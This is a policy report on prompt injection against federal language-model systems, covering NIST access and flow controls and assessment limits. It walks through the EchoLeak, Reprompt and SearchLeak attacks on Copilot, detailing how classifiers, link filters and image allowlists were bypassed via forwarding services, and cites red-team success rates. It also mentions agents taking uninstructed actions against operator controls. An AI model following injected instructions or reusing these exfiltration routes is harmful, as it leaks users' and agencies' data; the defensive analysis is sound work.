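# Least privilege and information flow controls against prompt injection in federal language-model systems

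## What prompt injection is, and how federal systems are authorized

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that is trained on a large amount of text and writes by predicting what comes next. The attacker plants instructions in material that the software passes to the model as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The damage depends largely on which files the software lets the model open, which messages it can send, and which other programs it can run.

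US government agencies are giving language models more access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services. The portal should add transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrollment later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

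Federal systems already operate under access rules much older than language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the civilian government, catalogues them in Special Publication 800-53. Two of these controls bear most directly on prompt injection. AC-6, least privilege, limits users and the processes acting for them to the access that their assigned tasks need. AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved rules on where information may travel within the system and between connected systems. Officials who approve language-model applications need to know whether these controls can contain an application after hostile text has taken over its behaviour.

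### One request, followed through

Suppose a grants officer asks an assistant on her agency's network to summarise the correspondence on an application and email the summary to her supervisor.

The application first assembles a prompt. The prompt begins with the system instructions, which the developer wrote in advance to define what the assistant is for, which tools it has, and what it should decline. The officer's request comes next. The software then searches the agency's files and adds the text of the letters that look relevant. This last step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is meant to improve factual accuracy without retraining the model, according to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*. One of the letters comes from the applicant, whom the agency does not know.

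A model's context window is all the text it receives for one response. The model uses this text to produce more text, some of which is for the officer to read and some of which may be a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its inputs. A tool call to send an email, for example, includes the recipient, subject and body. Ordinary software, not the model, parses the request and executes it under some account, often a service account that belongs to the application and not to the officer. The software then adds the result to the context window and runs the model again on the longer text. An agent is a model that software runs in such a loop, letting it choose and call tools until the task ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same sense.

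### No enforced boundary between instruction and data

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number. The system instructions, the officer's request and the letters become a single sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The model then computes the probability of each possible next token given the whole sequence, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), so a sentence in the applicant's letter enters the same calculation as a sentence from the developer.

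Developers try to keep the parts distinct by inserting special tokens to mark where the system instructions end and the user's turn begins, and by training models to give the developer's text priority over text from documents. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they shift the probabilities of the model's output. No component outside the model checks that it has treated the letter as content rather than as instructions.

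Processors handle a similar problem in hardware, which can mark a region of memory as non-executable and then refuse to run anything stored there, whatever the content. Christodorescu and colleagues ask how useful memory protection would be if that mark worked only with some probability. A monitor that correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests still allows the other 1%, and attackers can use search and optimisation techniques to find inputs that get through. Christodorescu and colleagues regard a provable defence on such a foundation as "challenging—perhaps impossible".

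NIST's glossary likewise defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The entry draws on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev, Oprea and Hamin (2025), which, according to MeriTalk, traces these attacks to a lack of separation between data and instructions. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, and asked for comments by 18 December.

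The taxonomy divides prompt injection by how the hostile text reaches the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it in as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the application fetches or receives it in content such as a document, an email, a web page, or the result of a tool call. The difference matters for access control because a direct attacker has an account on the system and, in a well-built application, can reach little beyond what that account allows. An indirect attacker needs no account. If the applicant's letter carries the injection, the hijacked assistant acts with the access of the grants officer or the service account, while the officer believes it is working for her. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed indirect injection through a single email.

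Indirect injection can also persist beyond a single request. NVIDIA describes a stored form in which someone with write access to a retrieval database plants a record. The software then adds that record to the prompt of every user whose question matches it. The first safeguard to fail in this case is ordinary access control over who may write to the database.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that making a model ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the developer or the user would break useful applications. An agent has to act on a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise one issue in a software tracker may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly decide to summarise both. In each case, text from outside changes what the agent does. They distinguish this from an attack by the provenance of the text and the scope of the change, and current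 agents have trouble establishing provenance. A web browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine the script accordingly, but agents have no such confinement, or at best a probabilistic one that depends on the model's training.

### How an agency gets permission to run a system

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, agencies must protect their systems in proportion to the harm that a failure would cause. The process begins with categorization under FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004. The agency takes each type of information in the system and rates the potential impact of losing its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. The rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest rating among its information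 types. The grants assistant might come out like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published programme guidance | low | moderate | low |
| Applicants' financial records | moderate | moderate | low |
| System as a whole | moderate | moderate | low |

A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the assistant's overall impact level to the highest value in the bottom row, which is moderate.

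That grade determines which controls apply from the catalogue in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This is the fifth revision of SP 800-53, which NIST last updated in August 2025 with Release 5.2.0. A control is a requirement, and it belongs to a lettered family, such as AC for access control. An enhancement strengthens a control or adds detail to it, and has a number in brackets. For example, AC-6 is the control for least privilege, and its enhancement AC-6(9) adds a requirement to log the use of privileged functions.

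Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. In AC-4 the blank is the flow policy. The system must enforce approved rules on the movement of information, but the agency writes those rules. An agency whose policy covers traffic between networks, but not what may pass from a stranger's letter into an outgoing email, arguably still meets the wording of the control. In the 2020 revision, NIST also stopped specifying in each control whether the organization or the system must satisfy it. When an agent combines one company's model, another's software and the agency's own accounts, someone has to assign those responsibilities separately.

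A separate volume, SP 800-53B, lists the starting selections of controls, or baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. AC-4 and AC-6 are in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. If an agency rates an assistant as low-impact because it handles only public information, it need not apply either control unless it chooses to add them. When the assistant can change records or send messages, the integrity rating should raise the system above low impact, but only if the raters consider the assistant's tools as well as its documents.

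Agencies adjust a control baseline to fit their own system, which NIST calls tailoring. An overlay is a tailored set of controls that many organizations can share, made for one technology, mission or environment. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay developers can select and modify controls, add implementation guidance, and fill in parameters. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI systems, two of them for agents.

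Once the controls are in place, assessors examine whether they work as intended, using procedures that assume fairly predictable software. Their findings go to the authorizing official, a senior official who is accountable for the risk of running the system, along with a security plan describing the system and its controls and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official may refuse authorization or grant an authorization to operate, usually with conditions. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. An authorized system can therefore have known flaws, including some that nobody knows how to fix, provided that the official has judged the likely harm tolerable. For a language-model application, the list of known weaknesses should include the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and the official needs to know how far the other controls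 limit the consequences.

### Sensitive information and the networks that carry it

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard, such as tax records, certain personal data and some technical data on weapons. The National Archives, which oversees the CUI programme, requires its confidentiality to be rated at least moderate. A system that holds CUI therefore starts from a baseline that includes AC-4 and AC-6.

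A 2009 executive order grades classified information by the harm that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably cause to national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Systems that hold classified information are national security systems, and a separate body, the Committee on National Security Systems, sets their categorization rules. The committee draws on the same NIST catalogue but keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate instead of merging them into one grade.

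The Department of Defense handles these levels on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, including CUI, and connects to the internet through controlled gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS, which the intelligence agencies also use, carries Top Secret. When two of these networks exchange data, the less classified network is called the low side and the more classified one is called the high side.

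Separation on this scale stops an outsider from contacting a model on SIPRNet, but it does not keep out text that outsiders have written. Analysts on classified networks need foreign news, intercepted documents and open-source reports, so agencies regularly move such material onto those networks, and it can contain hostile instructions. Sending anything back out is much harder, since the data would have to cross to a less classified network through a device built to prevent that.

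### Two changes of name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing statute until Congress or the President changes the definition. Agencies need not alter older documents.

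NIST renamed its overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The NIST centre that tests advanced models is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA) has a Super Intelligence Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov. This report uses "AI" because the statute and most of the relevant documents do, and because "SI" already stands for the system and information integrity family of controls in SP 800-53.

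Official usage has likewise moved to "Department of War", a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The legal name has been Department of Defense since 1949, as Straight Arrow's *Congress moves closer to renaming the Pentagon the Department of War* notes. The annual defense bill included a permanent change, but Congress had still not settled the bill in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). "Department of Defense" therefore also remains in use.

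### The question in exact form

An agent can do harm by departing from its task without any attacker, and federal guidance now treats this as a separate problem from prompt injection. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions against its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes actions resulting from a prompt injection, because an adversary instructed them. The recommended preparations, which include least-privilege access and strict lists of permitted network destinations, still overlap with those for prompt injection.

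Security engineers commonly test a design by assuming that one part has already failed, which here is the model. Christopher Cullen, a vulnerability researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives a reason to assume this. He believes a competent and well-placed attacker can use indirect injection to control the underlying system or stop it working, Security Boulevard (2025) reported. Many attempts fail, and better training makes more of them fail. An authorizing official can fairly consider this when estimating how often attacks will succeed, but it does not limit the loss when one does.

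So assume that the model obeys the attacker completely, while the accounts, flow rules, network connections and software that executes tool calls still work as designed. At each turn of the loop, the attacker chooses every sentence the user sees, every tool call and every argument in it. What can the application still not read, change or send?

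## EchoLeak: how one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at the AI security startup Aim Security found that they could steal internal data from a Microsoft 365 Copilot user by sending that person one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

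Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs. Like the grants officer's assistant, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching the mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats that the user can open. Only people inside the organization can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can add text to the mailbox it searches by emailing an employee.

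Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything or interact with the email. The victim does have to use Copilot, because the hostile email sits in the mailbox until the victim asks a question and Copilot's search returns the email as relevant. The model then follows the instructions in it.

### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had several safeguards meant to stop such an email from causing a leak. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explained how Aim's researchers got past each one.

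Microsoft ran incoming content through classifiers meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim's email got through because its instructions could pass for instructions to the human recipient. Ravia thinks this makes such emails inherently hard to detect, and adds that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce.

The attacker still needed a way to get data out of the hijacked model. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it could write a web address containing the data into its answer. If the user opened that address, whoever ran the server could read the data in its logs. Microsoft therefore removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed some of the ways to write a link. At this stage the attack still depended on the user clicking.

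A browser loads the images on a page without waiting for a click, and the same gap in the filter let through an image with an outside address. But the browser blocked images from the attacker's server. Microsoft had given it a content security policy, which lists the domains from which it may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

The allowlist included Microsoft's own domains. A Teams service on the list would fetch other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. Aim had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the user to accept an invitation.

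Aim also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited. The victim would have noticed at most a broken image, according to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

The attacker could take anything in the model's context, which included the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. The context held less than everything the user could open, but the email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive material available.

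### Report, repair and evidence of use

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He said the process took five months partly because the problem was new. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June.

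Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and Aim knew of no victims. Three days after disclosure, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025, a copy of the public vulnerability record). The technical details have less outside confirmation. Reddy and Gujral worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so the account of each stage rests on Aim, which sells guardrails, and on Microsoft's decision to accept the report and repair the product.

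Microsoft and NIST also disagree about the flaw's severity. Microsoft scored it 9.3, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity, which NIST did not. Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the security boundary of the flawed component, while NIST judged that it stayed inside. An assessor applying AC-6 and AC-4 to this case faces much the same difficulty, because it is not obvious which boundary the attack crossed.

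### Would least privilege have stopped it?

Copilot opened the victim's files with the victim's permissions. An access check tests whether the user may read a file, so every check passed.

Ravia nonetheless calls EchoLeak a breach of least privilege. He compares an email from outside the organization to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things on its behalf. Reddy and Gujral agree, and list AC-6 as the control that failed when Copilot drew the email into its context.

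This describes the attack well, but it doesn't fit the control because an email is neither a user nor a process acting for one, and it has no account or assigned tasks for an assessor to examine. The assessor would look at the employee's account and Copilot's rights, and could find both in order.

An agency could apply AC-6, the least privilege control, more tightly by treating each question as a separate task and letting Copilot open only what that question required. Less data would then be in the context, so an attacker would get less, but the material the user needed for the answer would still leak.

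### Two readings of AC-4

In EchoLeak, Copilot failed to keep an outsider's text separate from internal files. Both entered the same context window, and data could be sent out from there. The software developer Willison (2025) calls that combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose an agency writes its AC-4 flow policy as a list of permitted connections, as agencies commonly do for network traffic. The list lets the mail server accept outside email, Copilot read the user's mailbox, the browser load images from Microsoft's domains, and Teams fetch public web pages. EchoLeak used only connections of this kind. An assessor who compared the browser's traffic with the list would have found it correctly enforced, and the agency would have formally satisfied AC-4 even as the attack sent an internal file to the attacker's server.

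Reddy and Gujral list AC-4 and SC-7, the boundary protection control, among the controls that the attack defeated when it sent data out. They are right about AC-4 only if the agency's policy covered more than domain names.

Either of two rules about the information itself would have blocked the automatic leak, even though the classifier missed the email and the model obeyed it completely. The first is that nothing drawn from internal files may leave the organization unless the user directs it to a named recipient. To enforce this, software outside the model has to check the answer before the browser displays it, and has to treat a request to a forwarding service as a request to wherever that service forwards it. The second, cruder rule is that the browser never loads an address the model has composed.

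The agency could instead cut the flow at the other end by keeping outside email away from internal files. It is unclear whether Copilot's customers could have done this in early 2025. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But on its *EchoLeak* page, Aim Security blamed Copilot's default configuration and said organizations could set Copilot to disregard external email or restrict it with data loss prevention tags. If the second account is correct, an agency with a strict flow policy could have kept the hostile email out by changing the default.

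The setting would stop the grants officer's assistant from reading applicants' letters. Reddy and Gujral propose a less drastic rule, under which Copilot sorts sources into tiers by trust, answers from one tier at a time, and uses outside material only when the user asks for it. The officer could then get a summary of an applicant's letter, but not one that compared the letter with her colleagues' internal review, which is probably what she wants. To do better, the software would need labels on each piece of text in the context window and rules for what it may do when it combines text with different labels.

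Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey it. This defence depends on the model, which the attacker is assumed to control. They ran no experiments, but they expect controls on outgoing data, such as strict limits on where images may load from, to stop the automatic leak. They expect tagging and sorting by source not to stop it once the hostile text is in. This ranking seems sound, but Microsoft already limited image sources, and EchoLeak sent data out through one that was allowed.

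### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Varonis, a data security company, disclosed two more Copilot flaws in 2026. One, described in *Reprompt* (2026) and made public in January, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. When the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, text that the attacker had placed in the link became a request to Copilot. Microsoft's safeguard against leaking personal data through web requests covered only the first request. The attacker's server could then send further instructions in reply to each answer, even after the victim had closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw, and Varonis reported that it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

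Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) did concern the business product. Again the victim clicked one link to a Microsoft site. Copilot's search feature treated the text in the link as instructions and searched the victim's mail, calendar and files with the victim's full permissions. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and a Bing feature fetched the attacker's address.

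Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory of 4 June, rated SearchLeak critical, with a score of 6.5. Microsoft knew of no exploitation and had already fixed the flaw on its side.

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Email in the victim's mailbox | Text inside a link | Text inside a link |
| Victim's part | Asks Copilot a question | Clicks once | Clicks once |
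| Gap in the check on output | Missed some forms of link | Covered only the first request | Acted after the browser had loaded the image |
| Way out | Teams service | Copilot's own web requests | Bing feature |

In all three cases Microsoft checked outgoing data, but each check covered most, not all, of the cases it needed to. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the approved list named domains, and a service on an approved domain would forward a request to any address. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so fixing the Teams route left a similar one open for another year. Varonis advises customers to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exfiltration channel, and advises software makers to sanitize a model's output when it is displayed.

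The two later flaws also complicate sorting text by its source, because the hostile text in a link arrived where the user's request normally goes. A rule that treated the user's text as trusted and incoming email as untrusted would have let it in, unless the software also recorded that the user had not typed it.

### Copilot in government

Microsoft sells separate editions of its office software to government. The Government Community Cloud (GCC) serves civilian agencies and state and local governments. GCC High is for agencies and contractors under stricter rules, such as those on defence exports. The Department of Defense (DoD) edition meets Impact Level 5, the department's highest grade for cloud services that hold unclassified data.

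Only the GCC edition was live while EchoLeak was open. It launched on 13 December 2024, about a month before Aim's report. Narloch (2024), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*, described a chat assistant that drew on each user's Outlook mail, files and Teams messages, the features that EchoLeak relied on. Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability record lists the product only as "Microsoft 365 Copilot", so it doesn't show whether GCC had the flaw. The shared features make it likely that GCC did, although details such as the list of approved domains may have differed.

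Microsoft shipped the GCC edition with Copilot's web search turned off to keep sensitive information inside the government boundary. That setting would probably not have helped against EchoLeak, because the outgoing request came from the user's browser and a Teams service rather than a Copilot web search.

The DoD edition followed in August 2025 (Carlson, 2025, *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*) and the GCC High edition in December (Jones, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*), both after the EchoLeak repair. But Copilot Search had reached all three government editions by 2 April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Continuing our momentum*), two months before Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory. That advisory also does not mention editions. Of the three flaws, only Reprompt can be set aside for government, because it was in the consumer product.

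It is harder to establish how many federal employees use Copilot, because Microsoft's announcements give dates and features but no user counts. Discounts have encouraged adoption. Nextgov's *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers* (2025) reported an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, under which agencies with Microsoft's top office licence could have Copilot free for up to 12 months. Administrators in GCC High and DoD can now see their own numbers in a report of enabled and active users, which Microsoft (2026) marked as launched by August.

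The government editions have gained abilities that Copilot lacked when Aim attacked it. Carlson noted that the DoD edition launched without agents. By July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Declarative agents with Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026), customers in both restricted editions could build agents that call other software and start workflows. EchoLeak could only disclose what was in the context window. An injection that reached one of these agents might also change records or start a process, using whatever permissions the agency had given the agent.

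## Why control assessments assume software that behaves the same way every time

Before an agency puts an assistant like Copilot into service, an assessor has to report whether its controls work. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft checked what Copilot sent out, and the checks stopped ordinary cases. An assessor who tested a few of those cases would probably have concluded that the checks worked.

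Assessors work from SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's control catalogue. NIST (2022) published the fifth revision of SP 800-53A to match the catalogue's fifth revision, and updated it in November 2023.

### How an assessor reaches a finding

NIST breaks each control into determination statements, which an assessor can find true or false of a particular system. AC-6(9) has one, that the system logs the use of privileged functions. If a control has a blank, the agency fills in its own value, so an assessor of AC-4 tests the flow policy that the agency wrote. NIST (2021) asked for comments on this approach when it drafted the revision. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", as The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements* explains.

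The assessor can examine policies, designs and logs, interview the people who run the system, or test a safeguard "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior", in the wording of a copy on the document-sharing site CSDN. The assessor also decides how deeply to look and how many items to cover. For a large population, such as an agency's user accounts, a sample is enough.

Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the grants assistant enforces file permissions. She logs in as an officer who has no access to the procurement folder and asks for a file in it. The system refuses. She gets the same result with a few more accounts and folders, and writes "satisfied". Her finding covers thousands of requests she never made. She assumes, usually without writing it down, that the system will treat those requests the way it treated the ones she tested.

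### Why the same step fails for a model

Suppose an assessor is testing the claim that the assistant doesn't follow instructions in applicants' letters. She plants a letter containing a hostile instruction, and the assistant summarises it normally. To record a finding of "satisfied", she has to believe that the assistant won't follow the instructions in the next hostile letter either.

An assessor who tests file permissions can reasonably generalize from one request to others with the same account and file. The code decides access using only the account and the file's permission list, so it treats those requests identically, and the assessor can confirm this by reading the code. Nobody can work out from a language model's learned parameters which letters it will treat alike, so a test with one letter shows only how the model handled that letter.

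A language model can also receive a very large number of possible inputs. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A large number of inputs doesn't prevent assessment by itself. A password field also accepts more strings than anyone could try, but its code handles all of them by a few rules. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists the "enormous space" of possible natural-language attacks among the main difficulties of security testing.

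The same input can give different results. The software usually picks each next token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so an attack that fails once may work on a later attempt. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, tested attacks meant to make an agent take five kinds of harmful action. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each and 80% with 25 attempts.

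Developers can turn the randomness down until the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer. That makes the assessor's test repeatable but doesn't help her generalize from it, because the prompt changes if one word of the letter changes, the officer asks a different question, or the system retrieves a different letter alongside this one.

Finally, the provider may replace the model after the official has signed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model against 15 models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The upgrade helped here, but a finding about the first model would have been badly wrong about the second. A setting can matter too. Against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot,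 30% of the attacks succeeded when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

An agency can deal with some of this by requiring a fixed model version, turning the randomness down, and testing again after every change. But it can't narrow the set of possible letters without defeating the assistant's purpose, and it can't show that the letters it tested represent the rest. The argument against ordinary testing therefore applies even to a model that never changes and always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

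### Predictable behaviour on invalid input

One item in the catalogue, SI-10(3), seems to fit this problem exactly. It requires an organization to verify that a system behaves "in a predictable and documented manner" when it receives invalid inputs. myctrl.tools' *SI-10(3) Predictable Behavior* reproduces NIST's reasoning that unpredictable responses to bad input are a common vulnerability, and that a system should move to a known state without harmful side effects.

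Ordinary software meets this requirement fairly easily. A form that expects a date, for example, rejects a name and waits for another entry. Tenable's *Big Sur*, an entry in a set of automated checks for Apple's macOS, marks the requirement as inherently met by the operating system, so there is nothing to fix.

SI-10(3) covers only invalid inputs, which is a problem for a language model because a hostile input can count as valid. Under the base control, SI-10, NIST leaves the agency to define which inputs to check. If the agency defines validity by format, so that any readable PDF below a certain size is valid, the applicant's hostile letter is a valid input. SI-10(3) then does not apply to the letter, and the assessor can truthfully write "satisfied".

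The agency could instead count a letter as invalid if it contains instructions aimed at the assistant. This definition covers the actual danger, but the assistant must then behave predictably on every such letter, including those that no filter recognises. The assessor has no test for that and should write "other than satisfied". If the agency documented that the assistant sometimes follows these instructions, it would meet the requirement for documented behaviour but not for predictable behaviour.

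Some agencies will have to choose between these definitions. *SI-10 (03) Information Input Validation*, a compliance page from the software company Mendix, updated in June 2026, places the enhancement in the baseline for Department of Defense Impact Level 4, which covers cloud services that hold controlled unclassified information.

### The reference monitor

AC-25 requires a reference monitor, the component that decides whether each attempted access may go ahead. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and testing "the completeness of which can be assured", as quoted in The Art of Service's *Reference Monitor*. With the last condition, NIST accepts that testing supports a general claim only when the thing under test is small enough to understand completely.

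Some developers in effect use the model itself as the monitor. They write into the system instructions that the assistant must never send files outside the agency, and they trust it to refuse. An attacker can't alter the model's parameters, but he can tamper with its decisions because his text is part of the input. The model also has too many parameters for anyone to analyse completely. Christodorescu and colleagues note that no one can prove it will always enforce a policy. A second model placed in front of the first as a filter has the same defect.

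A short program that inspects every tool call can meet all three conditions if it is in the right place. Christodorescu and colleagues note that many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes. A monitor at that level would detect every click but could not tell whether the click sends a payment. They cite ceLLMate, a research system that checks the web requests the clicks produce, because a request shows what the action does. An assessor of AC-25 therefore has to check what the monitor can observe as well as whether any action bypasses it.

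### How often attacks succeed

In the January 2025 evaluation, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a Slack channel and a bank. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and encounters hostile text containing instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

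The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using a random part of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

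*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most.

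| Target, tested on AgentDojo | Existing attacks | Attacks designed for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Delimiters that mark which text to trust | about 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |

The second row is close to the tagging that Reddy and Gujral proposed for Copilot, which they themselves didn't expect to hold.

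Filters did only a little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers that scan text for injections. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. This was a hard test for the filters because the attacker could see each one's verdict and confidence score after every try. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which people got past the filters. On a selected set of cases, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one of the more than 500 participants succeeded in every case.

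These percentages cannot be compared across defences because Nasr and colleagues used each original paper's own test. They also gave themselves plenty of computing power, reasoning that a defence should not depend on the attacker having little of it. They showed that a reported rate near zero on old attacks is almost no guide to the rate on new ones.

Public competitions give much lower rates because they count every failed attempt by every participant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 report, describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their policies. Over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, worked. The report also gives the share of violation types that each model committed, which was 20% to 60% with a single query and close to 100% for most models with ten.

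Dziemian and colleagues reported on a later contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute and several AI developers. CAISI helped with the analysis. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by placing hostile text in something an agent read, such as an email or a code file. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it.

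In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

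Attacks were easier in the contest than in real life because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. They also warn that participants spread their effort unevenly. Developers have since released newer models, to which these rates don't apply. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is large enough to matter to an agency choosing one.

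### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an assessor runs 300 attacks against the grants assistant and none succeeds. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of her result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. But if the rate is 1%, an attacker who sends 300 letters still has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

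Both results come from the same equation. A test run with no successful attacks, however long, can't rule out a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of tries. To reassure an official, an assessor has to run many more trials than the attacker will, and sending more letters costs the attacker little.

If the official wants no more than a 5% chance that any of 10,000 hostile letters succeeds, the success rate per letter can be no higher than about 5 in a million. Demonstrating that rate with a test in which no letter succeeds takes roughly 584,000 trials, more than twice the number of attempts in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

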